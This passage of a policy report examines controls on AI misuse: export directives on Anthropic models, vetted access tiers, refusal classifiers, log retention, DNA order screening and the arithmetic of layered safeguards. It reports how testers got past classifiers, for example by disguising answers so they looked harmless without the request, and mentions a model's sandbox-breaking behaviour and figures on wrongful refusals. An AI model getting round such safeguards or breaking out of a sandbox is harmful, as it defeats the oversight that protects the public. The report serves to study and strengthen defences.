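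Anthropic then tested whether the bypass had given anyone a new capability. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from China, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, foreigners could still get what the reported technique offered from other models, despite the directive. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

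The government lifted the controls in two steps. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Some informal control remained, since Anthropic kept coordinating with the government as it widened access to Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

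Nationality was a poor criterion for a measure against misuse. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept Fable 5 while a German hospital's security team lost it. The criterion makes more sense if the worry was a foreign intelligence service, although one could presumably find an American to open an account.

The Commerce Department had not previously treated access to a model as an export, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Export law developed around sending an identifiable thing to an identifiable recipient. Hoefer asks what the export is when a model answers a question online: the weights, which never move, or the answer, or the capability behind it. He also warns that private letters can build up into something like a rule without public consultation. But letters can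 be issued faster than ordinary rules, which take months to write, and that speed matters if a model really is dangerous.

### China's draft list

China may settle on clearer rules first. By July 2026 its commerce ministry had met large technology companies to discuss limits on exporting their best models, according to Business Standard. On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*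 (2026).

The Chinese draft and the American letter differ most over online access.

| Measure | What needs a licence | Online access to a model | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Export of the weights of certain advanced closed models, as well as chips | Not covered | Never enforced; ended November 2026 |
| US letter to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | Giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person | Covered | Lifted 30 June 2026 |
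| China's draft, 16 October 2026 | Export of 23 AI technologies, including deploying restricted models overseas | Exempt | Draft; exporters must register meanwhile |

The Chinese ministry says that one aim is to prevent misuse. Exempting online access can still fit that aim, even though such access is the easiest way for a misuser to reach a model, because the company can close an online user's account. It has no such control over a foreign customer who has the weights.

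### Would a small group notice?

The chip rules would never affect most small groups. The November rule covers companies from listed countries, so it does not apply to four people in Manchester who rent chips from a British data centre, or to an American who buys one in a shop. Small groups also need far fewer chips than the limit. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes and fits in the memory of eight H100s, which is about 1% of the limit. Smaller models need even less, and the programmer Willison (2026) was running one with 27 billion parameters on a laptop in November. Kim also points out that retraining an existing model for a new purpose is much cheaper than building one.

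An exporter needs a licence for even one vial of a listed pathogen, because a single vial can start a culture. Regulators could not apply the same rule to computing power without requiring a licence for ordinary office equipment.

The chip rules may hinder small groups indirectly. Chinese laboratories publish the weights of many of their models, and if a shortage of chips slows those laboratories down, misusers have to wait longer before they can download capable models. This may be the most important effect of the chip rules on small groups, but nobody seems to have measured it. Controls on access to a model would affect small groups more directly, since they can apply to anyone who logs in, whether a gang or a foreign army.

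### Security or trade?

The security case for chip controls rests on what states might do with the chips. In an indictment that the Department of Justice announced in November 2025, prosecutors wrote that China seeks Nvidia chips for AI that would help it modernise its military, design and test weapons of mass destruction, and conduct surveillance. Such work can take thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. A limit of 750 chips should therefore slow a state programme without affecting most ordinary customers, and it can help even if smugglers get some chips through.

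Critics suspect that the controls also serve trade policy. *Business Standard* argues that governments have mostly used security as a cover for protecting their own industries, although it says it may be too soon to conclude this about AI. American policy on direct sales gives the critics some support. In January 2026 BIS (2026) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, and began to judge applications case by case. Some of the conditions in the Federal Register protect American buyers. Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of the volume sold for use in the United States, and they must not delay American orders. Another condition requires the Chinese buyer to keep unauthorised users from renting the chips remotely.

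From December 2025 to May 2026 the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. That is more than a thousand times the number a Chinese company may now rent abroad before the supplier needs a licence. The approvals included thousands of chips for companies that the Pentagon lists as allegedly having military backing. Nvidia had also given officials Chinese technology companies' comments on the sale conditions, though it isn't clear whether the officials changed anything as a result.

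Trade policy doesn't explain everything, however. The June directive took an American company's best product off the market, and Nvidia's customers lose business under the November rule. *Business Standard* makes a similar point about Beijing, which had used cheap models to extend its economic influence and would lose some of that influence by restricting them. Both governments probably have mixed motives. If security is the main one, officials should care most about who ends up using the chips, and the American checks on that look weak. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October 2026 although it was on the American blacklist.

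## What can AI companies and other suppliers see and stop?

An AI company can read what a customer asks its model and refuse to answer within seconds, which no bank or customs officer can do. But it usually cannot tell who is typing or what they will do with the answer. Its checks therefore work best on requests that would be dangerous from anyone, and least well when a criminal and a professional would word a request the same way. Similarly, companies that make synthetic DNA can read the sequence a customer orders but cannot see what the laboratory does with it.

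### Signing up

When someone opens an account with an AI company and says they test corporate networks for a living, the company sees an email address, an IP address that suggests a country and, for a paid account, a card. It can turn away people in sanctioned countries, although the Frontier Model Forum warns that users can disguise their location and that sanctions lists match the real threats imperfectly. Asking for a passport would tie the account to a person, which might deter some misuse. But a stolen identity can pass such a check, and honest people with reasons to stay anonymous would lose access.

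An AI company knows even less about people who use its model through another business's product. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026), OpenAI has less direct knowledge of the user, their systems and their purpose when a request comes through another platform, and it may restrict its more permissive models there. The platform may know its users well, but the AI company has to rely on the platform to check them.

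### One model under two names

Customers who want more than ordinary access have to apply for it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two versions released in November as the same underlying model, as were Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but only organisations that Anthropic has approved for security or biomedical work can use Mythos.

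Developers grade access this way because the same capabilities can help or harm (dual use). Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the public models therefore block most cybersecurity work, while approved defenders get more access. A developer could instead try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that filtering the training data can also remove what vaccine researchers need, and that with modest effort, people can sometimes restore knowledge that was removed after training. Fable keeps the knowledge and relies on safeguards, so anyone who got past all of them would in effect be using Mythos.

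Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of access for security work.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it permits | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and writing the tools for them | Two weeks, though demand has made reviews slower |
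| Specialized | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

An individual who applies for the first tier needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The second tier requires evidence of past work. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have registered at least a year ago, employ at least two certified testers and produce a recent contract, test report or client reference. A front company could register and wait a year, but it would find it harder to fake certified staff and clients.

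These checks cover the applicant, not each job. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance, but it mostly has to rely on their word. It also prohibits some uses in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. Its Blue tier gives approved defenders general models with looser safeguards, while its Red tier gives them models that OpenAI trained specially for security work. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports that in an internal test of advanced hacking requests, GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% with its standard safeguards and 2% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, completed 95%.

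The small gap between the first two figures shows that approval for Blue made almost no difference for this kind of work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes Blue as removing the safeguards around the general model. If so, the remaining refusals must have come from the model's own training, and OpenAI had to train a different model to get rid of them.

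In April the two companies seemed to disagree about how widely to share such models. OpenAI was opening its programme to vetted agencies at every level of American government, and its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, told CNN that the company should not be the only judge of who gets its tools. *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic was keeping Mythos to a small consortium and arguing for a slower approach. The difference has since narrowed. By October Anthropic expected many companies that do defensive work to qualify for its first tier. In November OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected Red customers before the rest. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that, by default, software can send requests to the model only from approved networks,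 which should make a stolen access key less useful.

### Refusals and filters

If the network tester stays with ordinary access and asks for help with a break-in, the first obstacle is that the model may refuse. Developers train models to refuse by showing them examples of refusals and rewarding the responses that people prefer. But the model has little information beyond the conversation. If the tester says that a client has hired them, the model can't call the client to check.

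The next obstacle is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that scan requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. When the classifiers on Fable 5.2 flag a request, an older model answers it instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology), according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A biologist with a harmless question may therefore get a weaker answer rather than a refusal. Because this makes wrongly flagging a request less harmful, Anthropic can set the classifiers more cautiously.

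Such safeguards work well if they block a large share of harmful requests and few harmless ones. Blocking a harmless request by mistake is known as a wrongful refusal. Companies seldom measure both rates in one test, but Anthropic did in January 2025, when it introduced its Constitutional Classifiers. Attempts to get round the safeguards of an earlier model succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, while refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. The tests on newer models mostly concern hacking. The table includes results by access tier from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

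| Model | What the testers tried | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known bypass techniques | The model complied with none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Requests for advanced hacking help | The model completed 1.5% |
| Opus 5.5, October 2026, ordinary access | Ten multistage hacking challenges, five attempts at each | Safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt |
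| Opus 5.5, Defense Access | The same | Safeguards blocked 46; four succeeded |
| Opus 5.5, Red Team Access | The same | Safeguards blocked none; 34 succeeded |

The Opus results suggest that the tiers work as Anthropic intends, since Defense Access is for analysing attacks, not carrying them out. All these figures come from the companies, though an outside partner ran the first test. A high block rate is also less reassuring when a test includes no attempts to evade the block. Anthropic says one set of its hacking evaluations of Fable 5 involved no such attempts, so it ran others that did. In one, it offered rewards to outsiders, who found no universal bypass (a technique that works on nearly any request) in more than 1,000 hours. Testers still find ways past safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal bypass of Fable 5 in a brief trial, and Anthropic's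 *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits government testers with finding weaknesses in earlier classifiers before and after release.

Wrongful refusals are harder to count, because somebody has to decide which requests were harmless. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, a figure that includes both correct and mistaken blocks. It also averages over all users, including the many who never ask about security or biology. A security professional would encounter far more blocks, and Axios reported in August that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models.

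In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If that is right, and customers made similar requests to both models, a rough estimate is that more than half of Fable 5.1's blocks stopped harmless requests.

Each company also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough to release such a model widely. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and said the safeguards were now ready. Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every bypass, but it wants bypasses to be slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale. To do that, it has to watch accounts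 over time.

### Why Anthropic keeps conversations for 30 days

Anthropic says the most sophisticated misuse is spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts, so a filter that checks one exchange at a time will miss it. The company used to let business customers choose zero data retention, which meant it analysed each exchange and then discarded it. Since the release of Fable 5, it has by default kept all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days.

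Stolen credentials are the clearest example. When a thief uses a company's access key, each request may look normal on its own. With a month of records, a monitoring system can detect that someone has started using an accounting firm's key to probe other companies' networks. Anthropic says that it does not train models on this data, logs every time a person looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic has not argued that 30 days is the right number.

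When monitoring flags an account, a human reviewer can confirm the misuse or find that the flag was a mistake. The reviewer can read a whole series of conversations but may still have to ask the customer whether anyone authorised a test.

Many banks, hospitals and law firms could not accept this arrangement, because they work under rules about who may see their data. Adding Anthropic as a company that stores it would have meant notifying their own customers and rewriting contracts. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on an alternative, which it describes in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It works in four steps:

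1. The customer stores the prompts and responses in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
2. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological or hacking capabilities, and for signs of stolen credentials.
3. The systems send any flag directly to the customer.
4. The customer's own staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything.

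In November Anthropic was testing this scheme with a few customers, including Salesforce and Stripe. The design should speed up human review, because a bank's security team can find out in minutes whether an engineer had a reason to ask a strange question. It suits cases where a thief or rogue employee is misusing the bank's account. It would fail if the customer itself were the misuser, because the warning would go to the people responsible for the misuse. Anthropic limits the scheme to eligible customers, which should exclude most front companies. If each firm holds its own logs, one person using keys stolen from several firms may also become harder to spot.

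OpenAI is testing a different division of the work, called Private Safety Processing. The data can likewise stay with the customer, but OpenAI receives a narrowly defined safety signal without the text behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI could then act against a customer it had reason to distrust while knowing little about what the customer had done.

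### Closing accounts and warning others

Once a company is convinced of misuse, it can close the account without a court order, immediately cutting the person off from a capable model. The person may still open another account, switch to a competitor or download an open-weight model. Identity checks make opening another account harder. Vetted organisations also have more to lose, because Anthropic can withdraw their special access at any time.

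The value of closing an account depends partly on whom the company tells. It may warn the owner of a stolen key, the intended victim or the police, within the legal limits described earlier. It can also warn its competitors. In March 2025 the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about weaknesses in their safeguards, threats they had seen and worrying capabilities in their models. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports on some of the operations they have shut down, which misusers can read too.

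Companies can warn each other about a bypass technique fairly easily, because the warning need not identify any customer. Sharing customers' names is harder. Privacy and competition law may restrict it, and a person put on a shared blacklist by mistake could lose access to every leading model at once, much as banks have shut out innocent customers. A company that keeps names to itself avoids this injustice, but the next company then gets no warning about customers who did misuse a model.

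AI companies could also warn suppliers of physical materials. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that they share what they know about AI-assisted misuse with the companies that make synthetic DNA. Someone who has used a model to plan an attack may next have to order from one of these companies.

### Screening DNA orders

To order a piece of DNA, a customer sends the maker its sequence as a string of letters, and the maker assembles the molecule and ships it. Before assembling it, a careful maker runs a know-your-customer check and uses software to compare the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Staff look at any close match.

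The maker has one advantage over an AI company because it sells a physical object, which it can hold back until it has an answer. But it sees only its own orders, not what the customer has bought elsewhere. The databases are also incomplete. The Frontier Model Forum noted in July 2025 that no law required screening and that some companies did not do it.

In the best-known test of the system, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. They placed orders with 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval, and reported in 2024 that 36 had shipped the fragments.

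The suppliers had not broken the law. American pathogen rules cover a 1918 virus that can replicate, and the separate fragments could not infect anyone. Few people have the skills to turn fragments into a virus, so the test is much better evidence about screening than about how easily someone could start a pandemic. But screening is meant to catch orders like these, and 36 of 38 suppliers failed to do so, which can hardly have been the fault of a few careless firms. A buyer refused by one company would have had little trouble finding another to fill the order.

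Governments have responded slowly. In 2024 the White House published a framework under which researchers with federal funding were to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. His administration's AI plan of July 2025 again called for screening as a condition of federal money, and for a system that would let DNA companies share information about suspicious customers. Such conditions would not cover private buyers, and most American oversight of biology has the same gap. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed a legal duty in December 2025.

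A Microsoft-led team found that AI-redesigned toxins could get past screening software. The team tested the software again after its makers fixed it, and it still missed about 3% of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work.

### Who pays for the checks?

A supplier pays for its own checks, while most of the harm from misuse falls on other people. Every flagged DNA order takes up a biologist's time, and a customer who tires of questions can switch to a company that doesn't ask any. An AI company that refuses too many requests loses subscribers, and one that stores conversations may lose banks as customers.

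Anthropic has already made exceptions to its retention policy under this pressure. The company says it needs stored data to detect the most sophisticated misuse, yet it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention until the new system was ready. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* extends the exception to approved security customers who already had it, so some organisations can use the version with the fewest safeguards while Anthropic keeps no record of what they ask. These customers are probably among the least likely to plan an attack, but their access keys would be the most valuable to a thief, and Anthropic gave stolen keys as a reason for keeping records.

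Commercial motives sometimes favour stronger checks. Large customers want to know if someone has stolen their credentials, and many already monitor their own staff. AI companies also want to stop distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers their models give. Anthropic has reported that the techniques now in Fable 5.2 cut the amount of data such competitors collect by 90% to 99%. Distillation gives the company a reason to look for suspicious patterns of use, apart from any concern about weapons. More accurate filters also help sales, because they annoy fewer honest customers.

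Fear of the government is another counterweight, since other developers saw Anthropic lose more than two weeks of Fable 5 sales because of the June directive. Buyers can also apply pressure, as the protein designers did by promising to buy DNA only from companies that screen. These pressures are uneven, because an obscure DNA maker has little reputation to protect and a buyer with bad intentions will not sign such a promise.

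A law requiring every supplier to run minimum checks would remove much of the advantage of skipping them, at least within one country. Such a law would be easier to write for DNA than for AI, because an inspector could place a test order for DNA and see whether it arrives. The California and New York AI laws let each developer choose its own safeguards.

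## How much protection do several imperfect layers give together?

Five layers that each stop half of attempts at misuse would together stop about 97%, provided that they fail for unrelated reasons and the misuser can't bypass them. Neither condition fully holds for the controls on AI, so they protect less than this calculation suggests. Nobody appears to have measured how much all five kinds of control achieve together, but the arithmetic helps show which improvements would matter most.

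### Five layers that each stop half

As an invented example, suppose a misuser must get past five layers in a row, and each stops half of the attempts that reach it. A quarter of attempts get past the first two layers, and 0.5^5, or about 3%, get past all five, so together the layers stop about 97% of attempts.

But the misuser can try again. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.96875^20, or about 53%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 47%. Someone who could keep trying forever at no risk would eventually succeed.

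In practice a failed attempt may end the campaign, because the police make an arrest or the misuser runs out of money or nerve. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, *c* the chance that a failure ends the campaign, and *S* the chance that the misuser ever succeeds. The misuser either succeeds at once, or fails, carries on and is back at the starting point with the same chance *S*:

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − c)S

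Solving for *S* gives:

S = p / (p + (1 − p)c)

With five layers and a 20% chance that any given failure ends the campaign, *S* is about 14%, no matter how many attempts the misuser is willing to make.

| Layers, each stopping half | Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Chance of eventual success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five | None | 100% |
| Five | 20% | 14% |
| Six | 20% | 7% |
| Five | 40% | 7% |

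Doubling the chance that a failure ends the campaign therefore helps about as much as adding a sixth layer. This favours controls that have consequences for the person they stop. A filter that only refuses a request leaves the misuser free to rephrase it, whereas closing the account and warning other suppliers makes the next attempt harder. Similarly, Batalis writes that people may be less likely to pursue a biological weapon if they expect investigators to trace it to them.

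The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. A filter that blocks a request today will probably block the same request tomorrow, so 20 identical attempts are only slightly more likely to succeed than one. But someone who learns from each refusal has a better chance with each new attempt.

### When one cause defeats several layers

Multiplying the layers' failure rates also assumes that the layers fail independently. Two layers that each miss 10% of attempts would then let through 10% of 10%, or 1%. Now suppose that in 5% of attempts the misuser has a stolen verified account that gets past both layers. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so in the remaining 95% of attempts it must miss about 5.3%. The share that gets past both is:

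0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

Together, the two layers miss about 5.3% of attempts, more than five times the rate if they failed independently. Adding a third layer with the same weakness hardly helps, because the stolen account gets past that one too and the total can't fall below 5%. A third layer that missed half of all attempts, but for reasons unrelated to the others, would instead cut the total to about 2.6%.

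Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that ten layers that each fail 10% of the time will all fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together. They compared seven methods of making AI systems behave as intended and found that the cheap, widely used ones shared almost all their weaknesses. They studied badly behaved AI rather than misuse and call their analysis exploratory, but their advice applies to both problems: a less reliable method can be the better investment if it fails for different reasons.

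Designers can miss a shared cause of failure even when they are looking for one. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems, which were supposed to back one another up. Nuclear operators reduce this kind of risk by using equipment of different designs or from different manufacturers, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024). The same paper warns that failure rates are harder to estimate for AI safeguards, because AI systems can go wrong in more varied ways than reactors.

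Buying safeguards from several AI companies may add less variety than it seems to. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. The experiment tested programming rather than misuse detection, but filters built on similar models could well share blind spots too.

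### Which of the five controls would fail together?

The five kinds of control are more varied than five filters inside one company, but some rely on the same documents or the same government. The judgements below follow from how each control works and seem to be untested.

| Controls | Likely to fail together? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial controls and supplier checks | Yes | A stolen verified account gets past both, and so does a front company with good documents |
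| Financial controls and transfer restrictions | Yes | Both depend on lists of known names and on finding hidden owners |
| Transfer restrictions and supplier checks | Yes | Licensing officials rely on what suppliers learn about their customers |
| National law and transfer restrictions | Partly | One government writes, funds and enforces both |
| National law and financial controls | Partly | Investigators use bank reports, but also have other evidence |
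| National law and supplier checks | Partly | Police may lack evidence if a supplier kept no records, but the threat of prison remains |
| Professional codes and national law | Partly | Both need people who are willing to report, and protection for those who do |
| Professional codes and any of the other three | Unlikely | A colleague can notice what someone is doing, whatever their documents say |

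The three pairs most likely to fail together all depend on knowing who the customer is. A stolen identity can defeat them, and so can a person with no criminal record who uses their own name and card, because the checks have nothing to find. Professional codes are probably the weakest of the five controls, but they still add some protection because the engineer or biologist who might object doesn't rely on the customer's documents.

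Checks on what the customer asks for can also work when identity checks fail, because a dangerous request or DNA sequence is the same whoever sends it.

Vetted access partly removes this advantage, because a supplier relaxes its filters for customers whose identity it has checked. For example, someone who steals an account with Anthropic's Red Team Access gets past the identity check and most of the filters at once, which leaves only monitoring of the account's use.

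A failed AI safeguard can also weaken a later control, since the model may then help the misuser get past it. Even if independent companies run both, the misuser can use what they learn from defeating one to defeat the other.

### The easiest way round

The arithmetic so far assumes that a misuser has to pass every layer, but there is often another route. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each layer stops half of the attempts that reach it, and that the route through a commercial AI account has five layers while another route, such as running an open-weight model at home, has two. About 3% of attempts would get through on the commercial route and 25% on the other. A sixth layer on the commercial route would cut the 3% to 1.6%, but a misuser who knew the odds would already be using the other route and would still have a 25% chance.

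A third layer on the weaker route would cut the misuser's best chance to 12.5%. A new layer at a step both routes share, such as buying DNA, would do the same and also add protection on the commercial route. This is partly why controls on materials are valuable.

The extra layer on the commercial route can still help, because some misusers don't know about the alternative or lack the skill to use it, and the alternative may involve a weaker model. How much it helps depends on how many people would switch and how much switching would hinder them. A test that covers only one company's accounts can't measure either.

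### How an extra layer can do harm

After the attacks of September 2001, many American experts wanted more guards at nuclear plants. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the plants less secure. He gave three reasons: common-cause failure, shirking of responsibility, and a false sense of safety that leads people to take more risks.

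Sagan's example of common-cause failure, included in extracts in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, is an aircraft engine. A second engine keeps the plane flying if the first one stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the other. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures would destroy all the other engines. If each engine failed on one flight in 1,000 (an invented figure) and a plane could fly on one engine, a single-engine plane would crash on 10 flights in 10,000. Two engines would reduce this to about 8, but three would raise it to about 12. Boeing used this type of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines rather than three or more.

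An insider is the equivalent of the fire when the layers are guards. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, recall that officials assigned extra security staff to India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, after death threats in 1984. One of the new guards and a long-standing bodyguard then killed her. Guards were responsible for 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites in one database. Controls on AI carry a similar risk, because every additional check on customers gives more staff access to sensitive records and creates more files worth stealing.

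Shirking happens because people, unlike engines, know that they have backups. Before the army major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, counter-terrorism offices in San Diego and Washington had both seen evidence of his emails to a suspected terrorist. According to Bunn and Sagan, each office thought the other was monitoring the emails, but neither was. A DNA company might likewise ask its customers fewer questions if it believed that AI companies had already stopped most of the dangerous ones.

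Sagan illustrates the false sense of safety with research showing that childproof caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. He also applies the idea to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened both the main and backup rubber rings sealing a joint in its booster rocket. Managers at the company that made the booster at first wanted to postpone the launch, but dropped their objection when a NASA official reminded them of the backup ring. Other accounts of the disaster blame pressure to launch on time or a culture that gradually accepted small faults, so Challenger is weaker evidence for Sagan's view than the aspirin caps.

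An AI company makes a similar trade whenever it releases a more dangerous model because its filters have improved. The public may end up no safer, or less safe if the company overestimated the filters.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had shown extra guards could backfire, but not how often they would. Sagan had modeled shirking by assuming that a single guard is 75% effective and that each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Under those assumptions, the force peaks at about 84% effectiveness with two guards and is useless with six. Bunn instead assumed that each added guard cuts the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. The force then reaches about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly as more join. If the cut is 5%, the force quickly becomes almost 100% effective and stays there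 for any realistic size. No public data showed which version was right, but Bunn thought Sagan's less plausible because experienced managers around the world employ large guard forces.

Bunn also pointed out that extra people can make each person more effective. A larger force can require two guards to be present for any critical task, so that one traitor can't act alone, and guards who expect to win are less likely to run away. Suppliers could likewise require two employees to approve access to their least restricted models. However, Bunn added to Sagan's worries that a site hiring guards in a hurry may vet them badly. He mainly recommended collecting data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in.

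*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) used a computer simulation to test Sagan's three reasons why extra guards can backfire. Insiders made extra guards counterproductive. Shirking wasted effort and made the insider problem worse, while overconfidence did no harm unless there were also insiders. The result for insiders depends heavily on the assumption that the site hires more guards without expanding its capacity to supervise them, so it supports expanding both together rather than hiring fewer guards.

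In a later guide, Sagan and Bunn still advise managers never to rely on a single measure. They cite a study of 120 types of tamper-evident seal in which testers defeated every type without detection, in about five minutes on average. In CISAC's recorded panel discussion *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan said that his exchange with Bunn had made both of them realise how little good empirical work there was on insiders.

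### Tests of combined filters

The best measurements of combined safeguards for AI come from Anthropic's tests of its own filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) paid testers to try to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a serious failure when a single technique extracted detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

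| Filters | Test queries | Serious failures | Failures per million queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One for requests and one for answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One that reads each answer together with its request | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| A cheap screen, then a stronger filter for whatever it flags | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The single filter did better than the pair, but the difference could easily be luck. It failed twice in 226,000 queries, compared with about four failures expected at the pair's rate. Still, the researchers have a good explanation for it. Each filter in the pair checked only half of the conversation, which left a gap that a misuser could exploit. Testers had done so by disguising an answer so that it looked harmless without the request.

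In the arrangement in the last row, a lightweight screen passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger filter, which decides whether to block them. An attack gets through if either stage misses it, whereas with layers in the usual sense it must get past both. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks independently, 1% get through when either filter can block, but 19% when both must agree. Requiring agreement also means fewer harmless requests are blocked. If each filter wrongly flags 5% of them independently, the system blocks nearly 10% when either filter can block and only 0.25% when both must agree. Anthropic limited the number of missed attacks by making the first screen very sensitive, so that it sent about a tenth of all traffic to the second stage.

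The same arithmetic applies to banks and DNA companies, where software flags a customer and an employee then decides what to do. Together, the two steps protect less well than the better one would if it could check everything alone.

Cunningham and colleagues added a different kind of detector to their final system, one that monitors the model's internal activity instead of its words. It picked up signals that the text filters missed, so the combination was stronger than either kind alone. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a technique that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions, and the system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The result supports combining different kinds of filter, though the paid tests probably understate what the best attackers can do. Experts outside the paid programme found universal bypasses of the earlier two-stage system, using automated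 tools and considerable effort.

### Estimates for whole systems

Filters are only part of what a misuser has to get past. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, offer a way to combine refusals, identity checks, filters, account bans and the repair of known weaknesses. They measure all of these in the time they cost a misuser. Their misuser is a novice with less than $30,000, and the calculation has four steps:

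1. Experts estimate how many such people try each year, how long they persist, and how the chance of success grows with time if they have a model without safeguards.
2. Paid testers try to get dangerous requests past the safeguards, and the company records how long this takes. Separate tests show how much time a banned user needs to get a new account.
3. The company adds this time to the time the misuser would have needed anyway.
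4. It works out how many people would still persist long enough to succeed, and compares the resulting harm with the harm expected if the model did not exist.

Written out, the expected harm per year is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

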